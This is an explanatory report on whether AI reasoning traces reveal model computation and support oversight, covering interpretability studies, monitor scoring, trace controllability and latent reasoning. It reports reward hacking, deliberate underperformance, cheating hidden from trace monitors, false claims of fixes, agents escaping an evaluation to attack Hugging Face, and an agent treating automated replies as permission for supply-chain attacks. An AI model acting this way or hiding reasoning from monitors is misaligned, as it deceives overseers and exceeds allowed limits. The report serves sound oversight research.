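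The probabilities a model assigns to tokens can also help predict whether its answer will be correct. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, tracked how uncertain five small models were at each token. On school arithmetic, uncertainty fell more steeply in traces that led to correct answers. Given a correct and an incorrect trace, their best predictor scored the correct one higher about 81% of the time. But on a set of logic problems, it did little better than chance for two of the five models.

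### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

Timing studies show when an answer settles but not how the network computed it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic.

A single number in a network usually takes part in many unrelated tasks, so it has no single meaning. The researchers therefore trained a replacement model that imitates part of the network with 30 million features, of which only a few are active at a time. They labelled features by looking at the texts that activate them. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of which features strengthened or weakened which others on the way to the output. The graph describes the replacement model, so they checked its main connections by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

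When the prompt was 36 + 59, the graph showed two paths that ran in parallel:

- One path worked with rough sizes. It combined a number near 36 with a number near 60 and arrived at a sum near 92.
- The other path dealt only with the last digits. A feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" led to "ends in 5".

The model answered 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked how it had got this, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the graph showed nothing like it.

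The model wrote this explanation after its answer, so the explanation couldn't have affected the answer. This case shows that a model can explain a correct method that it didn't use. It doesn't show that a model would ignore the carrying steps if it wrote them out before answering, when it could still use them. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model learning to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learning to add through adjustments to its weights that no text describes.

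The last-digit feature was also active when the prompt didn't ask for a sum. In a list of references, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of a journal. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so each volume's year is 1959 plus its volume number, and the feature for 6 plus 9 helped produce 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998.

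### Choosing the rhyme before the line

The same researchers gave the model a couplet's first line, which ended in "grab it". The model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" feature also made "like" more likely in the middle of the line, because "like a" can lead up to "rabbit".

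Interventions supported this account. Suppressing "rabbit" at the line break led the model to write a line ending in "habit", but the same kind of change had no effect at any other position. In 25 other poems, the researchers activated "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and 70% of the new lines ended with the chosen word.

STRIPS also worked backwards from its goal, but it produced a list of steps that anyone could read before the robot moved. The model's planned word was in its activations, and a reader of the poem would see it only at the end of the line.

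Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases. They found planned rhymes in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the replacement model may have had no feature for the planned word. The method also takes attention patterns (how much each token attends to earlier ones) from the original model and doesn't explain them. The published cases show that such mechanisms exist in one model, but not how common they are.

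### Concepts the model could put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for activations that correspond to words a model could output, whether or not it does. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, is a refinement of the logit lens. The logit lens assumes that a middle layer encodes words in the same way as the last layer, which is often wrong for earlier layers. The J-lens first translates the vector:

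lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*Jh*))

*J* is a table of numbers that records the average effect, over a thousand sample texts, of a small change at this layer on the last layer's vectors, at the same token and later ones. The function norm rescales the result, *W* turns it into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Leaving out *J* gives the logit lens. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that the vector generally makes the model more likely to write, now or later. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the part of the activations that a few of these words can account for.

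Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered 8. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider direction with the one for "ant", the model answered 6. On 50 prompts with a hidden step like this, swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

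Swapping the hidden concept worked in earlier layers than swapping the answer did, so the model seems to have used the concept to work out the answer. This is evidence against the possibility that the "ant" direction simply contains some of the number 6. In another example, a larger Claude model had to calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers, all before the model had written any of its answer.

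A model can also do some reasoning while it writes about something else. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about an old painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven". Bürger and colleagues had suggested that a network might reason about a patient's sex while its trace discussed something else. The painting example shows that this is possible for an easy sum when the model is told to do it, but not that it happened in the diagnoses.

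### What the lens doesn't show

A model can use information without routing it through the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish.

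In a second test, the model continued a text whose lines were all about the same length. It broke its own line in roughly the right place, so it must have kept track of the length, but the lens showed no numbers. Someone reading only the J-space would have missed the count. When the researchers asked for the length, numbers did appear, and swapping them changed the answer from 46 to 65. If a patient's sex influenced a diagnosis the way line length influenced the line break, neither the trace nor the lens would reveal it.

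The J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the activations. When the researchers suppressed its ten strongest words at each position, the model could still classify text and answer multiple-choice questions, and Anthropic reports that it still interacted normally. But it did much worse on questions with a hidden step. Its performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. The researchers attribute this to the written steps holding what the model would otherwise have to keep in the J-space. This supports the view that the trace serves as working memory.

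Unless researchers extend it, the lens detects only concepts that correspond to a single token. Its readings in the first third of the layers are mostly noise, so a concept might exist there in a form the lens can't detect.

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the model. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) commented as outsiders on Anthropic's report while its researchers were still revising it, partly in response to the pair's questions. The commentary is therefore closer to a review than to an independent replication. *J-Space*, an explainer on the website Hugging Face, repeats a small example on an open model, so outsiders can at least try the method.

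### Reading a planner's memory

A person could check whether Shakey's planner treated the door as open by looking for "door open" in its set of facts. The fact might be false, as several of Shakey's were, but nobody had to infer what the symbol meant because the designers had defined it. The table of actions listed what depended on it.

If someone changed the box's location in those facts from room 2 to room 3, every precondition and kernel that mentioned the box would use the new location. Gurnee and colleagues made a comparable change when they swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and made similar swaps with months, animals and numbers. The answer that fitted the new word ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. In most of the failures, the original word had barely appeared in the lens.

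The labels are also less reliable. A researcher who calls a feature "rabbit" after reading the texts that activate it could be making what McDermott called a wishful mnemonic. Interventions reduce this risk, because a mislabeled feature is unlikely to make a line of verse end in "rabbit". The J-lens takes its labels from the model's own vocabulary, which leaves less room for wishful naming. But a reader still can't tell from a label what the network will do with the concept. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often whether the model was naming the language of a passage or continuing the passage, but it affected only the naming. In Shakey's planner, by contrast, "door open" satisfied the same precondition of "go to room 2" every time, because people had written the operator that way.

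## What can an overseer learn from a trace that is not a faithful record?

An overseer usually has to judge an agent from a log of its actions and sometimes its reasoning trace, because examining activations takes too long or requires access that only the developer has. The trace can be useful even if it leaves things out or didn't cause the action, as long as it differs between runs in which the agent misbehaves and runs in which it doesn't.

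### Traces as testimony

People already rely on testimony in this way. A driver's statement to the police didn't cause the crash, and it omits most of what went through the driver's head. But if the driver admits to looking at a phone, the admission is still strong evidence that they did, because few drivers who had been watching the road would admit to that.

The robot in the first section sometimes wrote a remark about saving time before it cut through a room it should stay out of. Suppose that it takes this shortcut in 1% of runs and writes the remark in 60% of those runs and 3% of the others. For 10,000 runs, these invented figures give the following counts.

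| | Shortcut | No shortcut | Share with a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remark in the trace | 60 | 297 | 17% |
| No remark | 40 | 9,603 | 0.4% |

An overseer learns much more from the remark than from its absence. If the remark is present, the probability that the robot took a shortcut rises from 1% to about 17%. If it is absent, the probability falls only to 0.4%, and the robot still takes 40 shortcuts without any warning.

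The remark can be this informative even if it did not help produce the shortcut. But if the two are only correlated, a new task or more training could break the correlation, so an overseer would have to measure the percentages again.

Guan, Wang and colleagues argue in *Monitoring Monitorability* (OpenAI, December 2025) that, for most practical purposes, overseers don't need to establish that a trace is faithful. They point out that every partial view of an agent, such as a list of its actions or the activations at one layer, omits some of the computation.

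Official evaluators now define monitorability in similar terms, and their definitions do not require the trace to match the computation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research organisation that tests advanced models before their release. Its *Technical primer* (2 December 2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. Effective monitoring should let them detect mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions and strategies that nobody approved. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), an AISI paper published the same day, says that an agent is more monitorable the more reliably a monitor can catch it misbehaving.

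### Three kinds of test

To measure how often a monitor is right, researchers need to know what the agent really did, and they can't learn this from the trace. Guan and colleagues use three kinds of test that avoid this problem.

| Test | What the researchers know | Example | What the monitor looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | A change to the prompt altered the agent's behaviour. | A model learns that it won't be deployed if it shows advanced cybersecurity knowledge, and gives more wrong answers. | reasoning about the warning |
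| Process | A correct answer requires one of a few methods. | A model solves a mathematics problem that needs a particular theorem. | use of one of those methods |
| Outcome-property | The output has a property that they can establish without the trace. | An agent's code passes every test in a programming task that is impossible to do honestly. | a decision to cheat |

A monitor can easily spot signs of misbehavior in some traces. In one run with the cybersecurity warning, the model wrote, "So choose C to be wrong. Do it." In one run of an impossible programming task, it considered tampering with the program's clock and noted that this was arguably cheating. But in another run of an impossible programming task, it got around the tests without writing anything suspicious, then told the user that it had made the fix.

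In an intervention test, the researchers tell the monitor that the agent saw the warning, even in runs where it didn't. The monitor's instructions are then the same for both groups of runs, so it can tell them apart only by the agent's output. If the monitor finds signs of the warning's influence in a run without the warning, the researchers can count this as a false alarm.

Guan and colleagues accept that such a test can't classify every run. A model that gives a wrong answer after the warning may have done so on purpose or may not have known the right one. Bürger and colleagues raised the same problem about single runs in hint experiments.

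Process tests have a different weakness. They measure whether a monitor can spot a theorem, while an overseer is more likely to be looking for sabotage. Guan and colleagues include such harmless tests because developers may make misbehaviour so rare that there are too few cases to measure. They found some correlation between results on harmless tests and on misbehaviour tests, but only in current models.

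### Scoring a monitor

The score combines two rates. The true positive rate is the share of runs with the property, such as cheating, that the monitor flags. The true negative rate is the share of runs without the property that it does not flag.

score = true positive rate × true negative rate

If a monitor flags 90 of 100 runs that involve cheating and clears 80 of 100 honest ones, its score is the product of the two rates, 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that tosses a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Guan and colleagues adapted the formula for intervention tests, in which a single run can't be labeled with certainty.

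They preferred this to accuracy because accuracy depends on how often the agent misbehaves. If 90% of the runs in a test involved cheating, a monitor that flagged every run would be 90% accurate without using the traces. Two models that cheat at different rates would also be hard to compare by accuracy.

The score gives both kinds of error equal weight. A monitor that misses 20% of violations and raises false alarms on 10% of honest runs also gets 0.72, although an overseer of a power grid might much prefer the one that misses 10%. A high score also doesn't mean that a particular alarm is likely to be right. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of violations and correctly passes 99% of honest runs, for a score of 0.98. If 100 of 100,000 runs contain a violation, it catches 99 of them but also flags 999 honest runs. About nine in ten of its alarms are then false, so the overseer still needs another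 way to check each one.

### Reading the trace or only the actions

Guan and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI reasoning model, as the main monitor and varied what it could read. In one condition it saw only the agent's actions (the agent's final answer, its commands to other programs and the results of those commands). In another it saw only the trace, and in a third it saw everything.

The monitor did only moderately well when it saw just the agent's actions. It did significantly better when it saw just the trace, which the agent wrote before acting, and generally best when it saw everything.

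Part of this advantage probably arises because intervention and process tests are about what influenced the agent or which method it used, and a final answer may not show either. The tests of misbehaviour are closer to what an overseer wants to know, since an agent's actions can show that it has tampered with a test.

Longer traces were generally easier to monitor. Guan and colleagues found that a developer can therefore sometimes replace a model with a smaller one that writes more before it answers, matching the larger model's ability and making monitoring easier. The smaller model costs more to run in this case, and they call the extra cost a monitorability tax. With only actions or short traces, monitorability was generally quite low, which they say casts doubt on whether people could safely use future systems under those conditions.

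A weak monitor also became better at monitoring a strong agent when it wrote more reasoning before giving its verdict, and the extra reasoning helped more when the monitor could read the agent's trace. In another experiment, Guan and colleagues asked the agent follow-up questions and showed the monitor the trace that the agent wrote while answering them. This improved the score substantially on many of the tests, though they call the finding preliminary. The agent's answers may be inaccurate, because it is explaining something it has already done. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, explained its addition afterwards by describing a method it hadn't used.

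OpenAI's models tended to score higher than other companies' models when each ran at its maximum reasoning effort. Their traces may contain more information, or the monitor, GPT-5 Thinking, may be better at reading text from models like itself. The score depends on both the agent and the monitor, so a comparison that uses only an OpenAI monitor can't distinguish between these explanations.

### When the trace made a monitor worse

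AISI got the opposite result in a security simulation. GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model acting as monitor, reviewed records in which another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, had committed a violation. Exame reports that the monitor missed 19% of the violations when it had only the record of actions, and 51% when it also had the full reasoning trace.

According to Exame, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, doesn't state how many records the comparison included or explain why the monitor did worse. Without the number of records, readers can't calculate how much of the difference might be due to chance.

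Exame also does not report a false alarm rate, which may have fallen if the trace made the monitor more lenient in general. But even with no false alarms, the monitor's score with the trace would be at most 0.49 × 1 = 0.49. With actions alone, it would have scored higher than this unless it wrongly flagged about 40% or more of the harmless records.

One possible explanation is that the trace contained a persuasive excuse. Researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI see a similar risk when people review code written by AI agents, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026). The agent gives its own account of what it did and why, and the reviewer tends to accept the stated purpose, which makes the review less independent. The researchers drew this conclusion about human reviewers from an analysis of how the parts of such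 a system interact. They did not test the monitor in AISI's simulation.

AISI's pre-release tests of GPT-6 Astra show how an excuse of this kind could arise. The tests were run in a simulation, with the model's cyber safeguards switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model attacked software outside the scope of its task, for instance by deceiving developers with fake identities and adding harmful code to open-source projects. It completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply to use its best judgement. The model sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its trace that the reply was probably automated.

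Such a trace could mislead a careless monitor into concluding that the model had permission. Read carefully, though, it is more incriminating than the actions, because it shows that the model had registered a reason to doubt the permission and attacked anyway.

Exame reports a different concern from AISI, that models of the same family may share blind spots. If GPT-6 Astra wrote a bad argument for an attack, GPT-6.2 Astra might accept it for the same reasons. Researchers could test this by giving the same records to another company's model. But OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process full traces only with OpenAI models, which AISI said made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. Researchers could test the first explanation by removing only the agent's justifications from the traces and checking whether the monitor caught more violations.

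The result is compatible with Guan and colleagues' finding, which is an average over many tests with a different monitor. But it means an overseer can't assume that adding the trace will help. A cautious overseer could run one monitor on the actions alone and another on everything, including the trace, and investigate whenever either raised an alarm. In AISI's simulation, this would have missed no more than 19% of the violations, because it would have caught everything the actions-only monitor caught. It would also have produced at least as many false alarms as either monitor alone.

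### Evidence that doesn't transfer

A monitor can also fail when it has all the information it needs. Li and colleagues argue that evidence of faithfulness can't stand in for evidence of monitorability. They found an example of this failure in the traces DeepSeek-14B produced while checking 200 pieces of code for security vulnerabilities.

Li and colleagues first looked for a counterpart to the model's stated reasoning in its activations. Probes could detect whether a trace identified a weakness, but so could a program that used only the trace's words. The probes may therefore have detected no more than the text the model was reading. The researchers got somewhat better evidence by removing the variation along the probe's direction, which changed the model's verdict on 15 of 59 pieces of code. Doing the same with each of five random directions changed between 5 and 11 verdicts, so the probe's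 direction had only a modestly larger effect than a random one.

They then asked three OpenAI models to act as a jury and label each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury had the code, the trace, the model's answer and a reference answer. It still chose the right label only 42% of the time for DeepSeek-14B, whereas always choosing "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. Across DeepSeek-14B and two other models, it labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. With stricter instructions, the jury made the opposite error and accepted almost none of the analyses.

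In one case, the model wrongly reported that a program written in the programming language C reserved too little memory for two copies of a text. A null character marks the end of a text in C. According to the model's analysis, a null character in the middle would make the program count too few characters and then copy too many. But the counting and copying functions all stop at the same null character. For five characters, the program reserved 11 bytes, enough for two copies and an end marker. The jury unanimously accepted the analysis. An independent expert with the same materials rejected it, as did the researchers in their own review.

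The mistaken argument appeared openly in the trace, so the fault lay with the monitor. Two people who labelled DeepSeek-14B's analyses agreed moderately well with each other, but the jury agreed only slightly with either of them. They were judging whether each analysis was technically right, which may require more expertise than noticing an admission of cheating.

The second case study had the reverse result. Models answered factual questions with and without a hint that appealed to authority. On a small set of cases, a monitor correctly separated the answers that had changed from those that hadn't. Seven methods of examining the model's internals failed to find a compact mechanism behind the change, though one may still exist. The monitor's success doesn't show that it used any information from the trace, because a rule that used only the final answer did equally well.

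Li and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a claim about oversight should attach a licensing statement, which sets out whether the evidence justifies the claim. The statement names the property the monitor is supposed to detect and the material it reads, such as a raw trace or a summary. It also lists every link the claim depends on, from the model's computation to the monitor's verdict, and marks each as supported, unsupported or assumed. The conclusion is then classed as licensed, conditionally licensed or not licensed.

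Suppose a company claims its monitor would catch sabotage because it reads the agent's traces. The company would have to report whether anyone had tested the monitor on new cases of sabotage. To show that the traces help, it would also need to compare the monitor's results with and without them. AISI made that comparison in a simulation and found that the traces did not help its monitor.

### Motive after the Hugging Face attack

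Overseers can use a trace to stop an agent or to understand an incident afterwards. The second use mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

METR published an investigation of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scoring program worked, rather than stealing the answers.

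A record of which computers the agents entered might look much the same whether they wanted to steal answers or investigate the scoring. The motive matters for preventing another attack, because a company that assumed the agents wanted answers might hide the answer key but leave in place whatever had led them to investigate the scoring. What the agents wrote can help distinguish the two motives, even if no single trace is a full account of why its agent acted.

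An agent's stated reason may be a post-hoc rationalisation, so investigators have to compare it with what the agent did, such as which files it opened. Agreement among hundreds of agents is also weaker evidence than it appears, because these agents had been exchanging messages, like witnesses who discussed their stories before giving statements.

The investigation came out more than a month after the attack, and OpenAI has since tried to use the same kinds of evidence while agents are still running. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a system in which probes screen some of the activity, a reviewing model reads recent reasoning and tool use, and an investigating agent examines whatever the reviewer flags. OpenAI skips the probes for training runs of its most advanced models and for internal use of Codex, its coding agent, and instead has the reviewer check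 the end of every turn.

OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July through this system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI had strengthened the system after the incident and knew what to look for. The system also reads both traces and actions, so the replay doesn't show how much the traces contributed.

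Business Today also reports a live case from September, when a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. By then the model was already outside the limits OpenAI had set.

With Shakey, the overseer could intervene earlier. STRIPS finished its plan before the robot moved, so a person could read every step, check the plan against the domain model and refuse it. If they refused, PLANEX had no other steps to execute. If they approved the plan for fetching the box, they also approved every step PLANEX could take until it needed a new plan. A reasoning model also writes before it acts, and a monitor could hold back each command until it had read the preceding text. But approving that text settles only whether the next command may run, because the text doesn't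 bind the model to any later command.

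## Will reasoning traces stay readable as models and training change?

STRIPS could use only operators that people had defined, so its plans stayed readable no matter how hard the problem was. A language model's trace is mostly readable because the model first learned from human writing and its later training has largely preserved that style. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT*, a review of how developers train models with public weights, calls this a "happy accident". It also mentions that GPT-5 sometimes wrote gibberish in its traces.

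### Penalties for bad thoughts

In their 2025 paper *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the traces of a stronger OpenAI reasoning model for reward hacking, which means earning reward through a flaw in the scoring rule. The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* gives some of their examples. In one task, the model had to write a complex test function, but the scoring program checked only that the function ran successfully, so the model wrote one that always returned "true". In another, it made an empty imitation of the data analysis library Pandas and replaced 19 project files with such stand-ins until every test passed. The model often stated its plan openly in the traces, with remarks such as "Let's hack".

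The researchers then penalised the model for such thoughts during training. It learned to leave them out of its trace but kept cheating. To see why this can happen, suppose a model earns 1 point for passing the tests and loses 1 if the monitor finds a plan to cheat in its trace. An honest attempt passes 30% of the time, and a cheat always passes.

| What the model does | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
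|---|---|---|
| Tries honestly | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 1 | 0 |
| Cheats and doesn't write about it | 1 | 1 |

With the penalty, a model gets more reward for honest work than for cheating openly in its reasoning trace, but it gets the most for cheating without mentioning it. For a model that already cheats, hiding the cheating may also be a smaller change than stopping, since only the text of the trace has to change.

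Penalties don't always have this effect. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* notes that models learned to hide their reasoning in some earlier experiments, while in others the traces stayed legible despite the pressure. The table suggests one reason for the difference. The third row loses its advantage if the model needs to write out its plan to cheat, or if cheating earns no more than honest work.

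OpenAI says it aims to avoid grading reasoning traces during reinforcement learning, but it has reported doing so by accident for several models, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* says this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accidental grading would otherwise have caused.

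Anthropic has had similar accidents. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the company exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning traces to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes, and that this was at least its second independent incident of this kind. A company can therefore sincerely adopt the policy and still break it, and outsiders usually learn of a breach only if the company reports it.

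### Pressure that nobody aimed at the trace

Traces can become less informative even if no grader reads them during training. Developers have a financial reason to shorten traces, because they pay for the computation behind every token. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to reach correct answers in fewer tokens. A language model then graded its traces for coverage and legibility, using the 0-to-4 scales of Emmons and colleagues, and the researchers combined the two grades into one score, their geometric mean. On difficult science questions, the average score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 after 200 training steps. The decline is small, but the training rewarded only correctness and brevity, so it did not reward the model for keeping reasoning that a monitor needed but the model could answer without.

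Text about monitoring can also change how a model writes. Anwar and colleagues repeated an experiment by Haskins and others, who trained a model on two sets of made-up documents. The first set taught it to conceal product defects from customers. The second described a monitor that reads traces and a threat to shut the model down if the monitor found signs of concealment. None of the documents contained an example of disguised reasoning, and no reward depended on the trace. The resulting model still denied the defect in 55.6% of the conversations about a faulty product, and a monitor that read its traces caught only 39.5% of these denials. Developers train models on published text, which now includes many articles about trace monitoring. It is unknown whether ordinary training data has a similar effect, because the documents in this experiment were written to produce it.

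Reinforcement learning on correct answers has had mixed effects on reasoning traces. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* reports that it can make traces easier to monitor early in training, but that this depends heavily on the training data, especially its diversity and whether it includes instruction-following tasks. *Reasoning models sometimes output illegible chains* describes reasoning models whose traces contain arcane metaphors, highly compressed sentences or text that hardly resembles human language. Both outcomes are consistent with the reward formula given earlier, which has no term for what the trace means to a reader.

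### Can a model write its trace to order?

Trace controllability is a model's ability to change the form or content of its trace on instruction. It matters to overseers because a model with full control over its trace might leave out what a monitor checks for.

OpenAI and several universities built CoT-Control, a set of tests that measures how well models can control their reasoning traces. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes more than 13,000 tasks. Each combines an ordinary test question with an instruction about the trace, such as to write it only in lowercase, add a certain word to every sentence or avoid a keyword. The score is the share of traces that comply.

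OpenAI announced in March 2026 that no current frontier model it had tested followed instructions about its reasoning more than 15.4% of the time. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports rates as high as 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The maximums probably differ because that model was a year old and OpenAI didn't count it as current. Both accounts put the lowest rate at 0.1%. Models followed the same kinds of instruction between 37.8% and 69.3% of the time when they applied to the final answer, so the models usually understood what to do. In one trace, GPT-5.2 noted that it had used the forbidden word "XOR", then used it four more times.

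Controllability scores were lower for longer traces. They also fell during reinforcement learning, by more than a factor of ten in one small open model. Telling models that a monitor was reading their traces raised the scores by at most four percentage points. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk at the time, but said it didn't know why the scores were so low or whether they would stay that way.

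They soon rose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) compares three models on traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens.

| Model | Traces that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The restriction on length matters because Astra writes shorter traces, which are easier to control. AISI also found a rise in its own tests, from 48% for Sol to 93% for Astra, but added that control still weakens considerably over longer reasoning.

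In one of OpenAI's examples, Astra was told to alternate between lowercase and capital letters, and it did so throughout a correct physics calculation. GPT-5.5 spent much of its trace discussing the instruction and then broke it. A monitor could still read Astra's calculation, so this sort of control is harmless in itself. In another example, Astra was asked who was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything except the question. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, then gave the right answer, so the trace would be useless to a monitor. But recalling a name takes little or no step-by-step reasoning, so the example doesn't show that Astra could do the same with a long calculation.

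Unlike earlier models, Astra became better at controlling its trace during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant direct grading of traces caused this, and quite confident that architecture changes didn't either. It found that as this control improved, so did the model's abilities without a trace. The two could well be connected, because a model that doesn't need its trace to reach the right answer can write anything in it.

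### Doing more without writing

Korbak and colleagues argued that transformers have to write down intermediate results for sufficiently hard tasks. How much this protects an overseer depends on a model's no-trace capability, meaning what it can solve without writing intermediate text.

AISI measured this with problems from mathematics competitions. It made the models answer immediately and estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long a person needs for problems that the model solves half the time. The horizon was 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for GPT-6 Astra, more than eight times as long. AISI warns that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would make its figure too high. OpenAI also saw a large increase in its own tests, including on tasks where the model must immediately give a number and so has no room to hide its working in the answer.

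A person who needs half an hour to solve a problem usually fills a page with notes. If a model can solve the same problem without notes, an overseer can inspect only the answer. The estimate covers competition mathematics, though, and AISI did not have time to complete tests of Astra as an agent. An agent on a long task also has to keep track of files, commands and results, which may require more writing than a self-contained problem does.

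In November 2026, OpenAI published a study of how training had changed from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. Inc. Russia reports that the researchers found recent models increasingly able to solve difficult tasks without a detailed record of the steps. They linked this loss of transparency to greater ability, architecture, training methods and efforts to save computation. This claim is broader than the one in the system card, which ruled out architecture as a cause only of the rise in controllability.

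The researchers also cautioned that their measurements are indirect signs of risk. A model that can change its trace doesn't necessarily intend to deceive anyone, and in some tests the models with more control were no better at evading a monitor. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one. A model that can't keep a single word out of its trace probably can't disguise a whole plan, but being able to write in alternating capitals doesn't show that a model can.

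### Loops and vectors

A model can get better at working without a trace if it makes fuller use of the operations its layers allow, or if its designers make more operations available between tokens.

A looped transformer sends its vectors through the same layers several times before it writes a token, without needing additional weights. Each loop starts from the result of the previous one. For the earlier example model with 60 layers, four loops would raise the limit on successive operations between two tokens from 4,920 to about 19,700. The model still writes a trace, but it can do more of the work between tokens.

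Latent reasoning goes further and replaces the written steps by feeding the model's last vector, instead of a token, back in as the next input. If the example model took 10,000 steps this way, nothing readable would appear until the end, and the longest hidden chain would grow from 4,920 operations to about 49 million.

Designers have good reasons to want models to reason in vectors instead of tokens. A choice among 131,072 possible tokens carries at most 17 bits of information, while a vector of 4,096 numbers can hold thousands of times as much. Training could also adjust the vectors gradually, which it can't do with tokens. This would remove the obstacle that led Sheffield and colleagues to expect words in a trace to keep their meanings, and the vectors would never have had ordinary meanings. Overseers would then depend on tools such as probes and the J-lens, which have the weaknesses described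 earlier.

The Information, a technology news site, reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra is a looped model. OpenAI announced the same day that it would deploy the model with additional monitoring of its traces, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. Even if the report is right, the effect depends on the number of loops. Two loops would only double the limit on hidden operations, and a model may not use all the depth its design allows.

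### Astra's traces in ordinary tests

OpenAI also ran Guan and colleagues' monitorability tests on Astra without giving it any reason to evade the monitor. For most trace lengths, a monitor that read only the traces did worse with Astra than with Sol. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter traces, or almost none, and therefore often left out the evidence the monitor needed. The gap shrank when OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length.

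In two of the tests, a gap remained even then. One used health questions in which the prompt included the patient's own opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers overall, but its traces gave what looked like an independent medical argument, as in many of the hint experiments. Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did, so a monitor that read only those answers did better with Astra. On average across all the tests, Astra was easier to monitor than Sol when the monitor saw only actions and answers, but harder when it could read everything. OpenAI examined some of the apparent gains and concluded that they came from errors by the monitor or flaws in the tests.

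In adversarial tests, the traces of newer models can fail to show misbehaviour. OpenAI regards a model's alignment, meaning its tendency to do what people intend, as the main protection against harm and monitoring as an additional layer. If later models show similar declines, OpenAI expects to lose much of its confidence that its current monitors would detect many forms of misbehaviour. It says it won't accept a decline beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that a model is aligned, but it has not published the limit.

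AISI could generally understand Astra's raw traces, although they were more compressed than those of earlier models and contained more phrases with no clear meaning. AISI also had some early evidence that the traces become less legible later in a long task. Outside users receive only summaries of the traces, and on long simulated cyber tasks, up to 80% of the summaries were missing.

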